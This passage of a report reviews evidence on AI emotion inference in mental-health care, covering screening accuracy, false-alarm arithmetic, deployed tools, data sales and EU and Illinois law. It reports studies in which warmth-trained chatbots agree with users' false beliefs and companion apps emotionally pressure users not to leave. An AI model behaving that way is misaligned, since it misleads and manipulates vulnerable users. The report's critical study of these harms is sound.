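The correlation is evidence of criterion validity, but it could hold even if the emotion labels were wrong. "Approval" contributed most to the predictions, although the model's kappa for that category was only 0.29. In the transcripts, the label tended to pick out statements of agreement, acceptance and feasibility. Lalk and colleagues also report that a model based on the topics patients discussed predicted severity about as well as the one based on emotions. Still, the labels did carry some specific information. Sadness contributed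 more than any other negative emotion to predictions of depression symptoms, and fear contributed most to predictions of anxiety symptoms.

The model was much worse at predicting the therapeutic alliance, the patient's sense of having a good bond and shared goals with the therapist, with a correlation of only 0.20. "Curiosity" had the most influence on these predictions and, to the researchers' surprise, was associated with a weaker alliance. When they read the sentences labeled curious, some expressed frustration or confusion, such as "And you're a psychologist, or what?" A therapist told that a patient was "curious" could wrongly conclude that the alliance was strong.

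An earlier study by Eberhardt and colleagues, described by Lalk and colleagues, did compare automatic scores with what patients and therapists reported feeling, and found significant correlations. It used 85 transcripts and scored only how positive or negative the language was. Across patients, more negative language was strongly associated with more severe symptoms (0.66). For changes within a patient, the study reported a weaker correlation between more positive language and less severe symptoms (−0.29). Lalk and colleagues caution that figures from such a small data set may not be stable.

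### When a patient and the software disagree

Khaikin and colleagues interviewed 24 primary-care patients with depression by video about communicating with their doctor. They then analysed clips with three commercial models from Hume AI, an emotion-software company. The models analysed faces, tone of voice and words, respectively. The researchers could use recordings from only six patients. In the rest, the interviewer appeared on screen with the patient or the video quality was too poor, which suggests that the software could have difficulty with ordinary video calls.

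For each of the six patients, the team chose one short clip about a good experience with the doctor and one about a bad experience. They compared the three highest-scoring emotions in each clip with the patient's answers to questionnaires about trust and shared decisions. Four patients had reported good communication overall, but for three of them the software found negative or neutral emotions in the clip about a good experience. One man had rated his doctor highly, but his face scored highest for pain, sadness and distress. Another man had reported poor communication, but his face scored highest for amusement and joy in both clips.

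Khaikin and colleagues suggest that patients may give favourable answers out of politeness or because doctors have power over them, and that the software could reveal what they really feel. This is possible, and their concern is reasonable because five of the six patients were Black and may have had reasons not to criticise their doctors. But the software may also have been wrong, since a patient can trust a doctor and still look pained while talking about depression.

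The study can't show which of these explanations is right, because its questionnaires covered communication and trust, not what patients felt during the interview. If researchers treat agreement as evidence that the software works, and disagreement as evidence that patients hide their feelings, no result can count against the software. Asking patients to watch their clips and describe what they had felt would have been a better test. The paper also lists Hume AI as an author affiliation.

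### A feeling, a disorder and a risk

A developer can use the same low valence score to claim that a user feels bad, that they have depression, or that they may attempt suicide. Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Period it covers | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The user feels low | This moment | The user's own rating at the time |
| The user has depression | Weeks or longer | A clinical interview |
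| The user may attempt suicide | The coming days or months | A clinician's assessment, and what happens later |

The emotion a person feels or shows at a given moment may also not reflect their mental health. A healthy person may feel terrible on the day of a funeral, and a person with depression may laugh at a joke. Someone at risk of suicide may write calmly about their plans. In *Emotionally adaptive support*, a review of emotion technology in mental health, Schlicher, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between models that capture passing feelings and clinical questionnaires that measure persistent symptoms, and they see promise in combining the two.

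Companies don't always separate claims about measuring mental health from claims about assessing suicide risk. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* describes an app that more than 80 schools used to assess students' suicide risk, while the company promised on its website to "measure your mental health in five minutes".

A signal can indicate a disorder without indicating how someone feels now. *Unraveling the associations between voice pitch and major depressive disorder* compared Chinese women who had recurrent depression with women who did not. Lower pitch and slower changes in pitch distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.90. Sixteen pitch features were linked to the disorder, but only 11 were significantly associated with current symptoms. Genetic data suggested that those associations partly reflected an inherited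 predisposition. A woman who had recovered might therefore still have some vocal features of depression, and an app could wrongly report her as sad because of them.

### Screening for depression by voice

Kintsugi, a California company, developed one of the most extensively tested voice products, which analysed how people spoke but not what they said. Mazur and colleagues, three of whom worked for Kintsugi and owned shares in it, recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Participants answered "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more counted as moderate to severe depression.

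The team trained the model on 10,442 people and tested it on the other 4,456. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received a result | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| People aged 60 or over | 63.4% | 86.8% |

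The model missed about four in ten men who scored above the cut-off. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it was trained on too few male voices, or that it may have learned to associate deeper voices with not being depressed because depression is less common in men.

The figures also leave out 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, for whom the model returned "further evaluation recommended". Withholding a result is sensible when a model is unsure, but leaving these people out makes the model look more accurate. About 72% of the results it gave were correct, so only about 58% of all the people tested received a correct result.

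In this study, 69% of the people whom the model flagged did score above the cut-off. That share would be much lower in the general population, because more than 45% of the participants scored above it, while Mazur and colleagues put the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%. If 1,000 people received results and 86 of them were depressed, the same accuracy would give:

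correct flags = 86 × 0.713 = 61

false flags = 914 × 0.265 = 242

share of flags that are correct = 61 ÷ (61 + 242) = 20%

A clinic could still use the software to decide whom to assess first. But the PHQ-9 has only nine questions, and Mazur and colleagues report that its sensitivity and specificity are both 88%. A model trained to predict PHQ-9 scores needs some other advantage, such as reaching patients whom nobody would have asked to complete the questionnaire.

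Kintsugi also compared its software with a structured clinical interview, which is a better standard than a questionnaire. Its slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describe this study as a validation but don't report the software's sensitivity or specificity. They give an indeterminate rate of 35%, so about a third of patients might get no result.

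Kintsugi's depression-detection software never received FDA clearance. In *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, the company's founder, Grace Chang, announced that it was closing its commercial operations and releasing its core work for anyone to use. Hart (2026) reports in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that Kintsugi ran out of money while waiting to make its final submission, so the closure doesn't mean the FDA rejected the science. Hart also raises the possibility that employers or insurers could now use the software without clinical safeguards, but Chang considers underuse a more realistic danger than misuse.

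Other teams have continued to develop voice screening. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports accuracy comparable to the PHQ-9 in Brazilian Portuguese speakers. The study tested recordings of people counting from 1 to 10 and talking about their week. Because most earlier studies were small or tightly controlled, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) ran their test in a large US health system, in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*. The field still has considerable weaknesses. Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026), in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, note that few studies include patients who speak languages other than English and that most record people only once. A single recording can't show whether a patient's score falls as they recover.

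### Why most alerts about a rare risk are wrong

False alarms become a much bigger problem when an app screens for something rarer than depression. Imagine a service with a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, far better than Kintsugi's figures for depression:

correct alerts = 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

false alerts = 998,500 × 0.05 = 49,925

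share of alerts that are correct = 1,350 ÷ 51,275 = 2.6%

For every user at risk whom the detector finds, it also flags about 37 who are not at risk. It misses 150 others entirely.

The figure of 0.15% is realistic for a general chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A service for people in therapy would probably have a higher rate, and the same detector would then do much better:

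| Share of users affected | Correct alerts per million users | False alerts per million users | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 630 | 49,965 | 1.2% |
| 0.15% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 5% (imaginary therapy app) | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |

OpenAI makes the same point about rare conditions in a footnote, and warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve. The estimates also count only what users write, so someone who plans to die but asks ChatGPT only for help with a will would not appear in the estimate of explicit signs. Epocrates (2026) summarises a newer study of mental-health discussions in publicly available AI conversations, outside OpenAI's own data. The study calls for standardised reporting so that outsiders can compare chatbots and monitor changes.

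Detection is improving, but indirect signs are still difficult. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes how the company Mpathic tested six major models on 300 role-played conversations about suicide designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. A few months later, Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk. Role plays are good for finding dangerous failures, but a set of conversations that nearly all involve risk can't show how many false alerts a model would produce among a million ordinary users.

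Whether it is acceptable for only 2.6% of alerts to be correct depends on what an alert does. Asking 37 people an unnecessary but considerate question may be worth it to reach one person in danger, but sending the police to 37 homes would not be. If everyone flagged took a second, equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to the first test's, about a third of the remaining alerts would be correct (1,215 correct and about 2,496 false), but the number of people missed would rise from 150 to 285. Two tests that use the same message would probably make related errors, so a direct question to the user or a conversation with a clinician would be a better second step than another model.

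### Does responding to inferred emotion help?

Accurate emotion detection would not by itself show that patients benefit. Schlicher and colleagues report that early studies suggest emotionally adaptive systems may reduce symptoms and increase satisfaction, but that clinical validation is still limited. Results for whole chatbots are also mixed. Shroff (2026) reports in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* that a chatbot did not help with either condition around pregnancy and birth.

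Testing a whole product can't show whether emotion inference made a difference. Users may improve because a chatbot teaches a useful exercise, because they like having someone to talk to, or because time has passed. *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee* points out that depression and stress often rise and fall without any treatment, which makes control groups especially important.

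To isolate the effect of emotion inference, a trial would give every group the same chatbot and vary only the emotion information it received. The chatbot would receive no emotion scores in one group, inferred scores in another, and users' own ratings in a third. In a fourth group, it could receive other users' scores. If the inferred scores worked no better than other users' scores, any benefit would have come from the chatbot mentioning emotions at all, not from identifying them correctly.

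The comparison by Striegl and colleagues, in which better emotion estimates brought no significant improvement in users' ratings, is a small step towards such a trial. However, both of their chatbots adapted to emotion, and nobody measured symptoms over time. A full trial would also need many more people. For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting it is

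people needed in each group = 16 ÷ d²

Detecting a small benefit of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 400 people in each group, and Striegl and colleagues' test had ten. PAIR's users felt equally well understood whether its numerical estimates were good or bad, which is another reason for doubt. The two studies don't provide evidence of a clinical benefit, though they don't rule one out.

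Trials also need to record harm. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a systematic review of chatbot trials in which only two of the trials explicitly monitored adverse events, though more recent studies have begun to do so. A chatbot could produce a good average result by helping most users slightly, even if it repeatedly told a few frightened people that they were angry.

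### Where it could still be useful

The best argument for using these systems is that many patients get no assessment now. US guidelines recommend screening adults for depression when adequate follow-up is available, but Mazur and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 4% of primary-care patients are screened. Kintsugi argues in its slides that even a tool that gives no result for 35% of patients would greatly increase that share. This is a fair point if the alternative is no screening, but a weaker one if a clinic could send patients a questionnaire instead. Any form of screening helps only if someone is available to see the patients it identifies.

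Supporting therapists may be a safer use than replacing them. Questionnaires can't follow a patient's emotions from minute to minute, and human raters take too long to review every session. Lalk and colleagues propose giving therapists feedback after a session about moments when they might have raised or lowered the emotional intensity. A therapist who was in the room can reject a mistaken label, such as "curious" for the patient who was actually frustrated. The software would still need testing against therapists' and patients' own accounts before anyone used it to select which moments to review.

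Another possible use is early warning. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reports that language models could use teenagers' smartphone data to predict the emergence of depressed moods within days. Such a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows which feeling the data reflect, provided that it is accurate for new users and gives someone time to help. Researchers should compare it with a forecast based on a few of the teenager's own mood ratings, since simple forecasts of that kind did well in the SemEval competition. If the phone data add little, an app could ask for the ratings instead and collect far less personal data.

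## What deployed systems and studies of users show about harm

A wrong emotion score does no harm if nobody acts on it or believes it. Harm can follow when an app misses an emergency or raises a false alarm, when a user accepts a wrong label, when a chatbot changes its replies for the worse, or when a stranger obtains the record. Some of these problems have occurred in deployed products, some have appeared only in experiments, and others are still hypothetical. Several of the best-documented cases involve systems not known to score users' emotions, so they are indirect evidence about emotion scores.

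### Missed distress and false alarms

In 2014, the British charity Samaritans released Samaritans Radar, a tool to detect distress on Twitter. According to Responsible Data, a project on the ethical use of data, the charity knew of people who had written about suicide on Twitter, received no reply and then killed themselves. Radar was meant to give people a second chance to see such messages from their friends.

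According to Samaritans, Twitter users signed up to monitor other people's accounts, and Radar searched those accounts for words and phrases on a list. When it found one, it emailed the tweet to the person who had signed up, with a link to guidance on offering support. Researchers in Cardiff supplied some of the phrases after analysing websites where people express suicidal thoughts. They wrote on PsyPost that a test with 300 young people had helped to remove some false alarms.

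Many false alarms remained. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that people often write "I want to kill myself" as hyperbole. The Cardiff researchers had expected trouble with flippant remarks, such as a pupil saying that a boring maths lesson made them feel suicidal. Samaritans conceded that Radar was "not good at sarcasm and jokes yet", as How We Get To Next's *Together in Public* reports. The charity suspended Radar nine days after its launch and closed it permanently in March 2015.

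Errors were one reason. Another was that Radar sent its alerts to other people without the consent of the person who wrote the tweet. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* quotes a petition that warned of stalkers and bullies using the alerts to attack people when they were at their lowest. When people objected, Samaritans suggested that they make their tweets private or join a list of exempt accounts, according to Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help*.

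The false alarms were observed, while the danger from stalkers was a plausible inference from what someone could do with the tool. More accurate software would not have removed that danger, because a stalker gains most from a correct alert.

Missed distress is harder to observe than false alarms. A false alarm arrives in someone's inbox, and they can complain about it or mock it. But a message like "I'm fine, just tired" would not match any list of explicit phrases, so nobody would learn of the miss. The public history of a tool like Radar will therefore contain many more false alarms than misses, whatever the true numbers were.

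A company can look for misses by checking a random sample of the users whom its system did not flag, but this takes a lot of work when the risk is rare. The imaginary suicide detector with a million users missed 150 people and left about 949,000 unflagged:

unflagged users to check for each missed person = 948,725 ÷ 150 = about 6,300

A company that checked 500 unflagged users and found nobody at risk would have learned very little.

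Radar matched phrases and gave a yes or no, without computing valence or arousal. Its problem with jokes still applies to emotion scores, because a program that scores text by looking up its words will give a joke about dying a very low valence.

Crisis features in chatbots avoid one of Radar's faults when they respond to the user instead of a follower. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that in 2026 Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, described measures to direct users to support when they express thoughts of self-harm or suicide. The company also promised stronger oversight of conversations. Mistakenly showing a user a helpline link does much less harm than mistakenly emailing an acquaintance, so a developer can reasonably set a lower threshold for the link. It may still do harm if users learn to avoid the words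 that trigger it.

The existence of such a feature is not evidence that it works. Mpathic's role-play tests suggest that missed cases will be concentrated among people who only hint at their distress, but researchers would need to follow up with real users to learn how often a deployed chatbot misses someone in distress.

### When users believe the label

An app can also affect users by telling them how they feel. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) begins with a survey of 188 people, who showed strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many expected such systems to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

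In a second study, 64 participants saw feedback from a sensor that measured electrodermal activity, the changes in the skin's electrical conductance that come with sweating. The researchers had the system present the readings as signs of being "stressed", as signs of being "alert and engaged", or with no interpretation. These descriptions significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. Participants deferred to the system even though they had ways of testing whether it was right. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

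Stress and alert engagement differ mainly in valence, which neither skin conductance nor heart rate measures. The participants therefore accepted the part of the description for which the sensor gave no evidence.

The experiment changed the wording and not the data, so even an app with a perfectly accurate sensor could have the same effect if it attached the wrong word to the signal. This makes the result more worrying for developers, who can test a sensor much more easily than a word.

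The size of the effect is uncertain. If each participant saw only one description, there were about 21 people in each group. By the approximation used earlier for planning trials, groups that small can reliably detect only a difference of about

d = √(16 ÷ 21) = 0.87 standard deviations

Statistically significant results from small groups tend to overstate the true effect. The study also concerned sensor readings, which look more like medical measurements than a chatbot's remark that someone sounds sad does. People may find such a remark easier to reject, and at least one of PAIR's users did reject one.

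It is also unclear whether the descriptions changed what people felt or only what they reported. Barrett's theory allows for a change in the emotion itself, whereas in Russell's account the label would change only the person's awareness of it. Either way, a developer can't reliably measure an app's accuracy by comparing its output with what users report after seeing it. Suppose a user's valence is −0.2 before the app displays −0.6. The user sees the number, reconsiders, and reports −0.4. The developer records an error of 0.2, half the real error of 0.4. Something similar may have happened in Amano's study.

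This kind of deference could also help people. The researchers suggest that designers could exploit framing effects, and someone nervous before a job interview might benefit from hearing that their body is alert and ready. This description would be kinder, but the user would still be accepting it without good evidence.

The experiment supports a short-term effect on how people describe their emotions. It doesn't show that months of automatic labels could change how people understand themselves. For now, that concern rests on argument. It is strongest for people with alexithymia, because they are less able to check the app's answer against their own sense of what they feel.

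### Warm replies and wrong answers

A chatbot that detects sadness usually responds with more sympathy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a more sympathetic style makes models less accurate.

The researchers started with 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rewrote each reply in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten replies. The warm and original versions of each model answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

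The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on all four sets of questions. The increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 percentage points, and smallest for general knowledge, at 4.9. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
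|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical analyses, so the small differences between rows mean little. Sadness had a clearer effect. In 1,000 answers to people who said they were sad, the warm models would make about 119 more errors than the originals, compared with 74 more when the question stood alone. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are a poor guide to the typical effect, because they are larger than the average increase on any of the four sets of questions.

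In the researchers' example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects the mistake. The warm model's reply offers sympathy, then agrees that the Earth is flat.

Training a model on anything new can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself caused the extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The strongest evidence came from training three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved.

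The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, but together these checks are good evidence that training for warmth caused the errors. They also mean a developer who ran only the standard tests would probably miss the problem.

The messages in the experiment stated the user's sadness explicitly, and no program estimated valence. The experiment therefore shows a risk in how chatbots respond to emotion, even when they have identified it correctly. An emotion score could add to this risk if an app responded to low valence with more warmth, because it would then be warmer in the conversations where warmth reduced accuracy most.

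The closest evidence on such an app comes from another part of the study, in which the researchers instructed three unmodified models to be warm. PromptSense also works through the model's instructions. Errors rose here too, but by less and not as consistently. When users also stated a mistaken belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. A direct test of emotion scores would send a chatbot the same medical questions with a reported valence of −0.6, 0 or 0.6, or with no score, and count the errors.

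The combination that caused the most trouble could easily arise in a therapy app. A user might write, "I've been so low this week, and I think I can stop my tablets overnight now," which combines sadness, a mistaken belief and a medical question. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that such combinations may be rare in practice, in which case their tests would overstate the danger. They also used questions with clear answers, which much of therapy lacks. However, they report early evidence that warm models also agreed with users too readily in personal-advice scenarios. The models they tested are now old, and companies may train their models more carefully than the researchers did.

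People can be both warm and honest, as skilled therapists are. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on warm and honest replies, but it is unclear whether this would work.

### Emotional pressure at the goodbye

Some apps use emotional language to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular companion apps replied when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four casual messages with the app, and then the researchers sent a prewritten farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

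| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss out on, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. In some, the companion pretended to physically hold the user back.

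The study's abstract calls these "real farewells", but only the apps' side of the conversation was real. That is enough to show that commercial products were producing such replies. To test how the replies affect people, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

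| Reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

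All five kinds of pressure kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly goodbye did. The hint of something more to say kept people by making them curious, while anger led some people to write back and object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the difference. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including some whom the chatbot had just "grabbed".

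The most effective reply, the hint, was also the least likely to cause complaints. In a later experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated the app. They rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them significantly more likely to say that they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative replies would therefore keep using the hint even after removing the clumsier ones.

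This is good evidence that deployed apps put emotional pressure on users, but not that they infer users' emotions, which De Freitas and colleagues did not test. A goodbye was enough to trigger the replies, and the simulated user had expressed little emotion for an app to detect. The researchers also leave open whether the behaviour came from the models' training or from developers' instructions, and whether designers knew about it. On three of the apps, the conversations were with popular characters, and a possessive reply may be part of the character's role.

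An app could use emotion scores to target this tactic, for example by estimating loneliness from a user's messages and saving its strongest appeals for when the user seems loneliest. The study does not show that any app did this. Researchers could test whether it would work by choosing farewell replies according to each participant's mood in one group and at random in another.

None of the 200 replies from Flourish, a wellness app, contained this pressure, which suggests that it is avoidable. If the true rate were above about 1.5%, at least one reply would probably have contained it. However, Flourish was also the only one of the six apps without paid extras, so the study doesn't show how much of this result is due to the app's purpose and how much to its business model, and other mental-health apps might do worse.

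We don't know how much harm the pressure does. Even the most effective reply kept people chatting for only about 80 seconds longer on average, and the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they had just met. The experiments didn't track anyone's mood, sleep or friendships. In a further experiment, the effect was the same after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the hint works without an established relationship. Its effect could be quite different on someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year. De Freitas and colleagues name people who rely on these apps for emotional support as a priority for future research.

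### Who gets the record

Users also take a risk when they tell an app private things, even if it treats them well. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and arranged to auction its platform, including users' conversations. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) describes a legal challenge by 42 attorneys general, who say the sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, in some cases with characters that presented themselves as therapists or physicians.

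Some users may have thought that these conversations were confidential. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a "therapist" character that two consumer groups had tested: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." But Character.AI held the chats, so the character could not keep them private. The company's privacy policy had stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

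The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) also reported that the opening $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected its offer, and the contract named no parent company or investors.

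Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will keep running the service, that chats are moving so that users can keep their histories, and that no accounts or data of under-18s will transfer. It also says that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

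Both sides could be right, because the buyer may intend to run the service responsibly under a contract that leaves it free to change its mind. Adult users would then need the buyer to honour deletion requests, but the company didn't say in its announcement whether the buyer must do so. Harm from misuse of the chats is still a prediction, although the plan to transfer them is documented.

The sale also included inferences about users. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the company held risk scores for users it had flagged, and each chat was linked to these scores and to the user's profile and IP address. This shows that a company can store inferences about users with their conversations and sell both. It isn't evidence that Character.AI scored emotions, because the attorney general's statement doesn't explain what the scores measured or how the company calculated them.

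A stored conversation can reveal details the user typed that could identify or embarrass them or other people, while a stored inference reveals a claim about the user that may be false and that they may never have seen. If a therapy app stored a suicide-risk flag for each user, most of the flagged people might not be at risk, as the earlier calculation for a rare condition showed. Someone who obtained the flags without the chats could not check which were wrong, and users could not contest a flag they didn't know about.

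Scores are also easier to misuse in bulk than conversations. A buyer with a table of valence scores can list the 10,000 unhappiest users in seconds and show them advertisements. Finding those users from their conversations once meant having people read millions of chats, but a language model can now do it cheaply. An app that promises to delete its emotion scores but keeps the conversations therefore gives users little protection, because the next owner can recalculate the scores or infer things the original app never tried to measure.

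## Which laws and design choices limit emotion inference in care

Two of the strictest laws on emotion inference leave different gaps. The European Union's AI Act restricts systems that infer emotions from faces, voices and bodily signals, but mostly doesn't cover typed text. An Illinois law bars therapists from letting AI detect emotions from any kind of data, but doesn't apply that limit to companies that sell wellness apps. Many users' protection therefore depends on how developers design their apps.

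### The EU's ban at work and in education

The AI Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers companies that sell such systems and organisations that use them. It took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give two main reasons for the ban on emotion inference in workplaces and schools. Employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor, and the science is weak. The Act refers to limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, much the same problems that Barrett and colleagues found in research on faces.

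The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban also protects job applicants, contractors and volunteers. It prohibits a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers' anger.

The medical exception does not extend to every well-being app. The guidelines mention detecting depression and preventing suicide as medical uses of emotion recognition, but they list well-being apps for "making workers happier" under employment. An employer who gives staff an app that infers mood from their faces therefore cannot assume that calling it a well-being tool makes it medical.

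Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, which could matter for a school that wants software to detect students at risk of suicide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that the ban seems to cover only emotions, because its wording doesn't mention intentions. The European Commission reads the ban as covering both.

### Why typed words are treated differently

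The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this data includes facial expressions, voice, heartbeat and typing rhythm, even if it could not identify anyone. The content of written text is not included. A chatbot that scores the words "I'm fine, just tired" for emotion is therefore not an emotion recognition system, but it would become one if it also inferred sadness from how slowly the user typed.

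The Commission interprets the ban as covering only AI that infers emotions from biometric data, though a court could disagree. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission applies a definition from elsewhere in the Act that does, for consistency.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and monitoring. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a smartwatch that infers sadness or boredom from heart rate and voice as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results.

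| System | Position under the AI Act's emotion rules |
|---|---|
| An employer's camera that infers how staff feel | Banned, unless intended for medical or safety reasons |
| A therapy app that infers sadness from a patient's voice at home | Legal but high-risk, and the patient must know about it |
| A chatbot that scores only the words a user types | Outside the rules |
| A chatbot that also infers emotion from typing rhythm | The same as the voice app |

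The Act also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so detecting sadness in a voice counts as emotion recognition but detecting tiredness does not. An app that stores only a valence of −0.3 and an arousal of −0.6 does not label the state, and those values fit both sadness and fatigue. Since the Commission wants "emotions" read broadly, a developer would be unwise to rely on calling the result fatigue.

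Treating text and biometric data differently makes more sense as a privacy rule than as an accuracy rule. People have more control over their words than over their heart rate, so inferring emotion from biometric data can be more intrusive. But estimates from text can be just as wrong, as the companion app PAIR's estimates of arousal were.

Other rules may still apply to a text-based app. EU data protection law covers personal information, including emotion scores linked to a user. Software that counts as a medical device could also fall under the AI Act's separate rules for regulated products.

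### What applies now

The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI. They will apply to emotion recognition from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

An organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell people so by the time the system first analyses them. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page. The Commission's detailed guidance (2026) gives the example of a pop-up that tells players a game will record their faces to capture their emotions.

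For 16 months, a company must tell patients in the EU that its app infers emotions from their voice, but it doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The notice doesn't have to explain why the system is being used, though data protection law may require that separately. A patient who reads "this app analyses your emotions" may conclude that it does so accurately.

### What Illinois forbids therapists to do

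Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, is unusual in restricting emotion detection directly. It bars a licensed professional from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states", make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved.

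A therapist can't avoid the limit on emotion detection by reviewing the results, because the exception for reviewed results covers only treatment plans and recommendations. The limit applies to every kind of data, so using a program to detect emotion in clients' typed messages would violate it, as would using one to analyse their faces. It covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors, family therapists and several other professions. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the limit doesn't appear to bind psychiatrists.

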